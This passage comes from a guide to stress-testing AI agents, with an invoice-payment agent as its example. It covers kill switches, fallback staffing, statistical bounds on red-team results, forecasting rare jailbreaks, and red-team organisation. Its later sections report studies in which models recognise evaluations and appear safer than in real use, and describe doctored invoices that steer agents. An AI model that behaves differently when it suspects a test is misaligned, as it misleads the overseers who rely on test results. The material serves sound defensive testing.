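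Knight had some early warning. Before the market opened at 9.30 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit didn't stop any orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it, so anyone watching had to know the figure already.

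Knight also had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then began running the old function too, which increased the losses. According to the SEC, Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

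Knight had reviewed its controls the year before, but the review mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, which is the question a fault-injection test starts from. Testers could have made a copy of the router send every order twice, then checked whether anything stopped it.

### Testing the kill switch

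A kill switch cuts an agent off from the systems it uses. It needs testing because stopping the agent may not stop work it has already started. For example, the invoice agent might have sent 1,000 payments to the bank for release at 4 p.m. If someone presses the switch at 3.30 and the batch still goes out, it will contain, on average, five bad payments worth £30,000 in total.

Testers should press the off switch in a copy of the process while the agent is busy, and record when the last payment leaves. They should then look for scheduled jobs or other programs that the agent started, and test whether its login still works. A deputy should repeat the test on a Saturday, using only the written instructions. Staff also need an agreed trigger for pressing the switch, such as two suppliers reporting the same kind of wrong payment, so that nobody has to diagnose the fault first.

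*US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (Reuters, 23 November 2026) reports that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents after the Hugging Face incident. Four unnamed sources said banks were reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty or compromised agent and identify any processes it had created. One source said banks were also testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt the business.

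The claim about backup tests therefore rests on one person's account, and the article gives no results, such as how long the manual processes could last or how many cases a day they could handle. Reviewing a kill switch may also mean only reading its documentation.

### Four days without the agent

Suppose the invoice company stops its agent and needs four working days to find and fix the cause. During those days, staff pay 900 invoices a day by hand. After the restart, the company can handle 5,000 a day, but 4,000 new ones still arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only 1,000 a day.

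| Working day after shutdown | New invoices | Invoices handled | Still waiting at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 900 | 3,100 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 900 | 12,400 |
| 5 (agent back) | 4,000 | 5,000 | 11,400 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,400 |
| 16 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 400 |

The backlog takes 12.4 days to clear after the restart, or 16.4 days from the shutdown. If the company's tolerance for a backlog is ten days from the shutdown, it exceeds that limit by more than six days. It still meets its tolerance of 24 hours without supplier payments, because staff pay 900 suppliers every day. If the company measured only time without any service, it would see this as a success.

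Each day the agent stays off adds 3.1 days of catching up, so the company would have to restart it within about 2.4 days to meet the ten-day limit. The company could instead train enough people to pay 2,500 invoices a day by hand, or find a way to handle about 6,070 a day after the restart. Directors can compare the cost of these options before anything goes wrong.

These calculations depend on the figure of 900, which the company should measure. Clerks who haven't matched an invoice to a purchase order for two years may be slow at it, and some may have lost the permissions they need. A two-hour trial will reveal missing logins and out-of-date instructions, but it will probably overestimate how many invoices staff can process on a fourth consecutive day. The trial should include awkward invoices, because using only easy ones would overstate how fast the fallback is. When staff can handle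 fewer than a quarter of the invoices, someone has to decide which suppliers wait, so the trial should also test how the company picks the urgent ones.

### A backup can't undo a payment

Restoring yesterday's database after an outage can put a company back where it was. After a compromise, restoring a backup from before the supplier records were changed might correct them, but the £600,000 has already left the company's account. The genuine suppliers are still waiting for their £600,000, so the company has to find that money before it knows how much the bank can recover.

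If the company restores its whole payment system to a date before the fraud, 20,000 invoices from the past five days will appear unpaid, and the agent could pay nearly all of them again. Staff should restore the supplier records without erasing the payment history, and they can test on a copy of the system whether the software allows this.

A bank can reverse a wrongly refused loan in its own records, but the applicant may already have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost the house they wanted to buy. The bank has to find the affected people, decide each case again and work out what it owes them. In a test, staff could take 20 wrong refusals planted for the test through to a draft letter and an offer, which would take longer than changing each record to "approved".

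Finding the bad decisions may take longest. At 900 a day, rechecking 20,000 past payments takes over 22 working days. If the clerks who would pay new invoices by hand do this work instead, and the agent stays off until they finish, almost 89,000 invoices will be waiting.

If the change history reliably shows that the criminal altered only five suppliers' records, staff need to check only the 100 payments those suppliers should have received, which takes about an hour. But if the fault is in the model, any of the 20,000 payments might be wrong, and the change history can't narrow the search. The company should test both cases.

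Before the agent returns to normal work, the company has to check that it makes the right decisions, and should do so using invoices whose correct payments staff have worked out independently. Comparing the agent's new output with its old output is a poor method because the two can differ even when nothing is wrong. Kraishan found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After checking the invoices, the company can run the original faults again, let the agent propose payments for a day while clerks release them, and raise the agent's limits gradually.

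The last check is that nothing from the test remains in the live system. In October 2011, the trading firm Knight Capital ran a weekend disaster recovery test with test data. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

### Planting errors for human reviewers

Many companies rely on a person to catch the AI system's mistakes. They can measure how well this works by adding payments with known errors to the reviewer's normal queue. The testers keep a private list of these payments and block them at a later step, so that a missed error does no harm. They count how many errors each reviewer catches and how many correct payments each reviewer wrongly stops.

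The rate of planted errors affects the result, because people may check more carefully when they expect to find errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a simple model in which checking is worthwhile only when the error rate exceeds κ ÷ (c − R), where κ is the average time to find an error, R is the time to repair it, and c is the loss from missing it, all in minutes. Suppose a wrong account number takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and missing it loses £6,000. At £30 an hour, that loss equals 12,000 minutes of staff time, so the threshold is 5 ÷ 11,990, or about 0.04%.

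When 0.5% of payments go to a criminal, checking is well worth the clerk's time. But a clerk who has seen no fraud for years might believe that only one payment in 10,000 is wrong. That is below the threshold, so in this model the clerk checks nothing and every bad payment goes through.

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs written by another AI system. When the reviewer was given an error rate that was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it was given the true rate. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment included no people, but it is directly relevant to companies that use one AI model to check another.

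A test with one error in every ten payments could therefore make the clerks look much better than they are. At the realistic rate of 0.5%, planting 40 errors requires 8,000 payments, or almost nine days of work at 900 a day.

Studies of people checking AI decisions give mixed but mostly discouraging results. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. If the invoice clerks did equally well with a full day's payments, they would stop about nine of the 20 bad ones and nearly 400 good ones. Someone would then have to review more than 400 stopped payments to find the nine bad ones.

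The experts also didn't always correct the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI system was wrong, and 17% where it was right. A company's test should therefore record whether the clerk stopped the payment, because a clerk may think an account number looks odd and approve the payment anyway.

Wrong advice can also make skilled people perform worse. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output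 critically.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong automated advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. A criminal who waits until an AI agent has worked well for a year benefits from the same trust.

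Some errors are almost impossible to see one case at a time, because a single refusal can look reasonable even when the overall pattern discriminates. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) summarises a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were just as likely to follow an AI system that had not been programmed to be fair as one that had. Testing for this kind of error therefore means comparing hundreds of decisions.

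Reviewers also can't catch what never reaches them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that nothing in a legal draft shows which important case the AI system left out, so a reviewer would have to redo the research to find it. Similarly, if the invoice agent wrongly discards an invoice, the clerk who approves payments never sees it. Testers should deliberately create some of these omissions and check whether anyone compares the invoices received with those handled.

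People can also do better with AI than alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers checking whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a ruling without the defendant's participation. An AI assistant that cited its evidence raised their average accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time spent on each requirement by over 25%. Those averages combine good and bad advice, so they don't show how often the reviewers caught the assistant's mistakes. The citations may have helped by making each claim quick to check. An invoice agent could similarly show the clerk the old account number beside the new one, with the date of the change.

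Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested two cues together in a trial with 72 doctors. One was a traffic light based on how accurate three other language models rated ChatGPT-5.1's advice, and the other was a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy. Half the cases contained planted errors, and doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. The plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. The invoice company might gain less, because three more models reading the same altered supplier record would probably all approve the payment.

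## How much does a clean test result prove?

Suppose the invoice company has repaired its process, and the red team sends the agent 300 newly doctored invoices, none of which diverts a payment. The team can use this result to set an upper limit on how often such attacks succeed, but not to prove that the agent is safe. Even the upper limit holds only if the team meets several conditions that are easy to violate.

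### What 300 failed attacks rule out

Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another. The chance that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. Any higher success rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests, so a team that sees none can report a 95% upper bound of about 1%.

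The bound for n clean attempts is the value of p that makes (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3 ÷ n when n is more than about 30. A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 clean attempts.

A single success among the 300 would raise the bound only to about 1.6%. It would also give the team a working attack to study, which may be more useful to the company than the lower figure.

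### An attacker gets more than one try

Even a 1% success rate matters, because a criminal can send many invoices and may need only one to succeed. In the tabletop scenario, a single doctored invoice cost the company £1.2 million. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Clean attempts in the test | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at that bound |
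|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

If the team makes only as many attempts as the attacker will, a clean result proves very little. To show that the attacker's overall chance of success is at most 5%, the team needs about 58 clean attempts for each one the attacker can make. The agent could process 5,840 invoices in less than 12 hours at its usual pace, but writing that many attacks that differ in ways that matter is much harder.

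The 63% also depends on every attempt having the same chance of success. Suppose a criminal has ten kinds of doctored invoice with an average success rate of 1%. If each kind works 1% of the time, picking one at random and sending it 100 times gives a 63% chance of at least one success. If one kind works 10% of the time and the others never work, that chance falls to 10%, because the criminal has to pick the right kind. Sending each kind ten times would raise the chance to 65%.

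In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate this spread from a limited number of attempts. They attack each of a set of harmful requests repeatedly and fit a curve, called a beta distribution, to the requests' success rates. One parameter of the curve, α, determines how fast the share of requests that the model still resists shrinks. Going from n to N attempts per request multiplies that share by (n ÷ N)^α. If half the requests have worked after 100 attempts each and α is 0.4, about 80% should work within 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.5 × 0.1^0.4).

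When the method used 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000, its average error was 1.66 points according to the paper's abstract (1.25 according to the introduction), compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. In one comparison on GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after a single attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. The fitted curve applies only to the requests and attack method that produced it. Fitting it also requires some successful attempts, so a team whose 300 attempts all failed cannot use it.

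### Three hundred attempts, or thirty?

Suppose the 300 attempts came from 30 doctored invoices, each sent ten times. Copies of the same invoice tend to succeed or fail together, so the team learns less from the tenth copy than from the first. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones.

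With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 attempts count as about 55 independent ones and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.3%. If all ten copies always gave the same result, the 300 attempts would count as only 30, and the bound would be 9.5%. The team can't tell from a clean test which figure is right, because it can't measure a correlation when every result is the same. It can use an estimate from an earlier test in which some attacks worked, or report the 9.5% to be cautious.

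Repeating an attack and rewording it can reveal different weaknesses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five fairly small open-weight models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when asked each one once, but 74.0% harmfully at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. The researchers then had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. They estimated that one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from Phi-4, while one rewording of it had a 19% chance.

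A team that sent the original wording 10,000 times would probably have seen no successful attack, while 20 tries with the rewording would almost certainly have produced one. Testers still need repeats to measure how reliably a known attack succeeds. But when they want a bound that covers many possible attacks, 300 different invoices are more useful than 30 invoices sent ten times each.

Even a test with 300 unrelated invoices covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. Suppose one wording in 10,000 works every time. The success rate across the testers' wordings is then 0.01%, so their test will probably be clean, but a criminal who finds that wording will succeed on every attempt. Attackers who adapt to a defence search for such wordings. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a success rate estimates a quantity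 that testers must define by stating what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue, and what attackers know and can do.

More efficient statistics don't remove this limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures rare behaviour by breaking it into steps. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long response, one in ten of those produces a longer one, and so on through four steps, the final behaviour has a probability of one in 10,000. By generating new prompts near the worst ones at each step, the researchers needed as few as 200 tries to estimate the probability of extremely long responses. But they built their prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different model's vocabulary for this conversion. They describe the results as controlled reference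 measures rather than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### When the grader makes mistakes

These calculations also assume that the team knows which attempts succeeded. The team can check the copy's payment records to see whether a payment was diverted. But if the goal is to extract another supplier's prices, the team might use a language model to grade thousands of replies, and the model will make mistakes.

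Suppose the grader misses 20% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures, and it reports that 2% of 10,000 attempts succeeded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction first published in 1978 for imperfect tests such as medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-flag rate)

Here that is 1% ÷ 79%, or about 1.3%. About 99 of the 200 attempts the grader flagged as successes were failures, and it missed about 25 actual successes.

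When successes are rare, false flags matter most. If the grader wrongly flagged 2% of failures instead of 1%, the corrected success rate would be zero. If staff check 100 failures by hand and find that the grader flagged one, its actual false-flag rate could plausibly be anything from almost zero to about 5%, which makes the corrected figure nearly useless. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval, so the interval is wide when the hand-checked sample is small. At low success rates, a company can also have people check all 200 flagged attempts, which removes the false flags and leaves only the missed successes to estimate.

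A completely clean report from this grader should make the team suspicious, because the grader would normally flag about three of 300 failed attempts by mistake and has only a 5% chance of flagging none. The team can check that the grader works by slipping in some replies that do contain the prices. If it catches 80% of them, the 1% upper bound on the share of attempts it would flag becomes an upper bound of about 1.2% on the share that succeed.

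### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Bounding an attack's success rate at one in a million takes about three million clean attempts, which few companies could run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast rare failures from a much smaller test by measuring how close each attempt came to succeeding. A doctored invoice that fails once might have one chance in 1,000 of working, or one in a billion. Testers can estimate this chance, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability, by sending the invoice many times or, for some behaviours, by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs.

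The forecast depends on how the highest of these probabilities grow as the sample grows. Suppose the team measures 1,000 doctored invoices. The riskiest 1% each have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance of working, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 10⁻³ chance. Moving from the riskiest invoice in 100 to the riskiest in 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that each further tenfold step shrinks it by the same proportion, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The riskiest of 100,000 invoices should then have about a 2% chance of working, 20 times the highest chance in the test.

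Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. They then extend the line to larger numbers of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, gives reasons to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one. The forecast probabilities also give the chance that at least one of n queries succeeds, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed.

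The main experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models, all now old, with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

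To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although many other answers would have been just as harmful. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The method requires that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues never forecast beyond a thousand times their sample size, and they warn that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

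Later work has found that these conditions matter a great deal. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast made from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the worst of another 2,050 prompts.

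Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors partly to rare kinds of input. In a game where attackers try to extract a password, they made 0.32% of the prompts much more dangerous than the rest. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, but a deployment of 891 prompts usually contains at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts can't predict the effect of the dangerous ones. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits, which a company that rents its model usually can't do.

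Angell and colleagues got better results, using 30% of their reworded questions to predict the worst risk among the other 70% quite accurately. But they split the questions at random, so both parts probably contained rewordings of most of the same original questions. Their result supports the method when the test sample is representative, but the toxic prompts show that it can be less accurate otherwise.

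Small samples can mislead even when the fit looks good. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured a related but different quantity, how heavy the extreme end of a model's toxicity scores was. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the model's input seemed to have a large effect, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was about 30 times smaller.

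Measuring low probabilities also takes many runs. Sending each of 1,000 invoices 1,000 times takes a million. Angell and colleagues reduce this number by altering a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often, then giving each harmful answer less weight according to how unlikely the original model was to produce it. Their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using a separate method to measure individual probabilities more precisely before making a forecast. Neither improvement helps if the test lacks the kind of invoice a criminal will send. A high forecast is therefore a good reason to delay a launch, but a low one is only weak evidence that launching is safe.

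### When a result expires

A test result applies to the version of the process that was tested. Knight Capital lost money partly because it had changed some code without retesting it, and an AI agent can change without anyone at the company modifying it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives some idea of how much misbehaviour rates change between model releases. The researchers had a new model continue conversations sampled from real use, and compared the predicted rates with those observed after release. They also tried assuming that the previous rate would stay the same. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of 20 comparisons, and the simulation was more accurate than the old rate in eight of those 11. In the other nine, where rates changed less, it was more accurate in only three. The invoice company could do something similar by running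 last month's invoices through a new model before switching to it.

A company can decide in advance which changes will trigger a new test.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | The agent may respond differently to any invoice | The full test |
| Somebody edits the agent's instructions | A new line about clearing the queue may make it less careful | Saved attacks and ordinary invoices |
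| The agent gains a tool or permission | An attack that used to fail at the last step may now succeed | Attacks that fooled the model but did no harm |
| The agent starts reading a new source of data | Outsiders may be able to plant instructions there | New attacks placed in that source |
| Researchers publish a new kind of attack | The old test didn't include it | Invoices that use the new method |

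Some changes happen without notice, so the company should also set an expiry date and ask its provider for a fixed model version if one is available.

A regression test reruns saved cases after a change to see whether anything that used to work has broken. Checking for a large effect takes only a few attempts. Suppose one doctored invoice worked 36% of the time before a repair. If the repair had done nothing, all ten of ten new attempts would fail only about 1% of the time, so ten failures are good evidence that the repair stopped that invoice.

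Small changes are much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a success rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, the team needs about 2,300 independent attempts on each version. Each retest should also include some new attacks, and the team should report the results of those attacks separately.

### What the report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless use of success rates to comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate. A similar problem arises when one tester counts single attempts and another counts the best of 50. The model's settings can also affect results. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, changing how randomly the model chose its words barely affected the average success rate of a single attempt, except at the highest settings. But it greatly changed how success was spread across the prompts, and therefore what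 an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly.

For somebody else to use the number, a report needs to give:

- the attacker's goal, what counted as success, and who or what graded the attempts, with the grader's error rates
- the number of successes and attempts, how many of the attacks were really different, and whether the rate is per attempt or per goal
- how the testers chose their attacks, what they knew about the agent, and whether they could adapt after seeing its responses
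- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and data, and any differences from the live process
- the upper bound, the assumptions behind it, and the date or changes that would make it expire.

For the test of 300 invoices, the report could state that the red team sent 30 different doctored invoices ten times each to a copy of the live process, and that the copy's payment records showed no diverted money. The 95% upper bound on the success rate of such attacks would be 9.5% if repeats of an invoice always gave the same result, and 1% if they were independent. The report could add that the team knew the agent's instructions but didn't rewrite any invoice after seeing a response, and that nobody checked whether the agent had recognised the test. The result would expire after six months, or sooner if the model, instructions, permissions or data sources changed.

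## What do these exercises fail to show?

The red team could lower its upper bound from 1% to 0.1% by sending 3,000 doctored invoices instead of 300. But the company would learn very little from the extra invoices if the agent could detect that they were fake, or if managers ignored the team's findings.

### Testing the model and missing the process

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming focuses too narrowly on models. They want red teams to question a project at seven stages, starting with the first proposal, when the team would ask whether the job needs AI at all. At the design stage, the invoice company's team might ask why an agent that pays invoices can also edit bank details. The last stage is retirement, when the team might check whether a replaced agent's login still works. Sending doctored invoices to the new agent would not reveal this. Disused software can still cause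 harm, as it did at Knight Capital, whose trading losses came from a function it had stopped using nine years earlier.

Majumdar and colleagues don't compare how many faults broad and narrow tests find. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to AI systems, whose behaviour varies from one run to the next.

One advantage of narrow tests is that a company can repeat them exactly. After the invoice company removed the agent's permission to edit bank details, the red team's invoices still fooled the model in 34 of 100 attempts, although no money moved. Suppose a new version of the model raises that figure to 60. A test of the whole process would still show no diverted payments, because the record system blocks every change. Only the narrow test would show that the company now relies more on one permission setting, which somebody could reverse by mistake.

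Majumdar and colleagues recommend doing both kinds of test, with each guiding the other. Microsoft's red team already attacks complete systems, as Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. The invoice company could keep the narrow test for routine retests and save the broad questions for a yearly review or any proposal to give the agent a new permission.

### Pressure on the people who test

Managers can weaken even a well-chosen test by scheduling it too late. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI systems or worked closely with testers. Eleven described red teams that started only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem can be expensive and delay the launch.

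One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team got into a weather prediction system through a back door and paused the sensors linked to it. Managers were furious and ordered the team to stop.

Many teams also had too few people or too little freedom to choose what to look for. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Some testers worked from lists of banned words, which limited what they could look for. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant firm in AI safety because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

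The interviews show how an exercise can go wrong, but not how often. The participants were 26 years old on average, more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and some had recruited others from their own networks. Most of their work concerned harmful content. Ren and colleagues excluded two people whose work was probably the most similar to testing an invoice agent. Both tested AI systems in textile manufacturing, and they were excluded because their work concerned faulty products rather than harm to users.

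Hiring an outside firm may not remove the pressure. The two testers who described the boss's hint and the order to stop worked for outsourcing firms. Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams from the start of development, when changes are still cheap. The invoice company could also have its red team report to a director with no stake in the launch date, and agree in writing that only the person named in the permission document can halt the test.

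### Copies without the mess of real work

The invented suppliers in the test copy are likely to be tidier than real ones. Suppose 60 real suppliers change their bank details in an ordinary week, but the only changes in the copy are the five that the red team causes. At 20 minutes a call, a clerk who phones about every change will catch all five in 100 minutes. In the live process, the clerk would have to make 65 calls, taking more than 21 hours. The test would show that phoning catches the red team's changes, but not that the clerk lacks the time to make all the calls in the live process.

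Majumdar and colleagues warn that workload and user behaviour in live systems often differ from what developers expected, and that under heavy load one failure can trigger others. They don't estimate how often this invalidates a test. At the invoice company, the last working day of the month might bring twice the usual number of invoices, and hurried clerks might approve payments they would otherwise question.

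The company can make the copy more realistic by replaying a month of real invoices, including the duplicates, credit notes and bad scans. It should first replace each account number with an invented one, using the same replacement every time that number appears. Otherwise, suppliers would seem to change bank accounts with every invoice.

Staff also behave differently when they know an exercise is coming. They keep their phones nearby and look up the procedure the night before. Bad results from an announced exercise are therefore more informative than good ones. A team that takes 90 minutes to stop the agent when it expects trouble will probably need at least as long without warning, but a ten-minute response shows only how fast the team can be at its best.

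### When the agent recognises the test

An AI agent can also behave differently in a test than in real use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test, and they measure it in several ways. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a live system. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

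Other researchers count how often models mention a test unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used another model to check the output of six open-weight models for signs of awareness.

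| Models | What researchers measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Share of runs in which the model reasoned about being in a test, in tests for scheming | Up to a third | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Rate of stated awareness over the course of training | Rose from 20% to 80% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, then 4.6 | Mentioned a test without prompting | 11.0%, then 2.3% | Donnelly and colleagues |
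| Claude Opus 4.5, then 4.6 | Recognised a test when asked afterwards | 12.5%, then 45.5% | Donnelly and colleagues |
| Six open-weight models (2026) | Outputs with any sign of awareness, however weak | 0.17% to 6.1% | Heidari and colleagues |
| Twelve models (2026) | Telling tests from real use when asked | Scores of 0.76 to 0.89 | Li and colleagues |

The newer of the two Claude Opus versions recognised tests far more often than the older one but mentioned them far less, so a low rate of stated awareness isn't reassuring. Stated rates are low for many recent models. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), they stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. Among the developers' own models that Li and colleagues tested, the newest from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had the highest score in its family.

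Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve the problem. Heidari and colleagues found internal signals that separated test prompts from real ones, but these signals hardly matched what the models wrote. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test. They tried three kinds of tool that read a model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. Even if such tools worked, a company that rents its model couldn't use them.

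The type of task seems to matter. The model added its symbol to 99.7% of answers on one set of exam-style questions, but to none on a set of harmful tasks for agents. An invoice looks much less like an exam question, so the invoice company's agent may be somewhat less likely to recognise a test unprompted. However, Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models scored up to 0.95 on agent tasks when asked directly, so an agent may be able to recognise a test even if it doesn't do so on its own.

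Several experiments suggest that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, usually making it look safer. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic weakened internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Bharadwaj, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, summarises work by AISI and the company Goodfire that also found that models' stated awareness of being tested inflates their measured safety.

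Recognising a test can have only a small effect on a model's behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared responses when the model's reasoning included a sentence treating the request as a safety test with responses when researchers removed that sentence. Keeping the sentence raised the refusal rate by 3.94 percentage points. When the sentence treated the request as a test of ability, the increase was 0.77 points, which could be due to chance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it studied the change in behaviour in depth on only one model.

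Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. An invoice agent might likewise pay a doctored invoice in a test because the bank is obviously fake.

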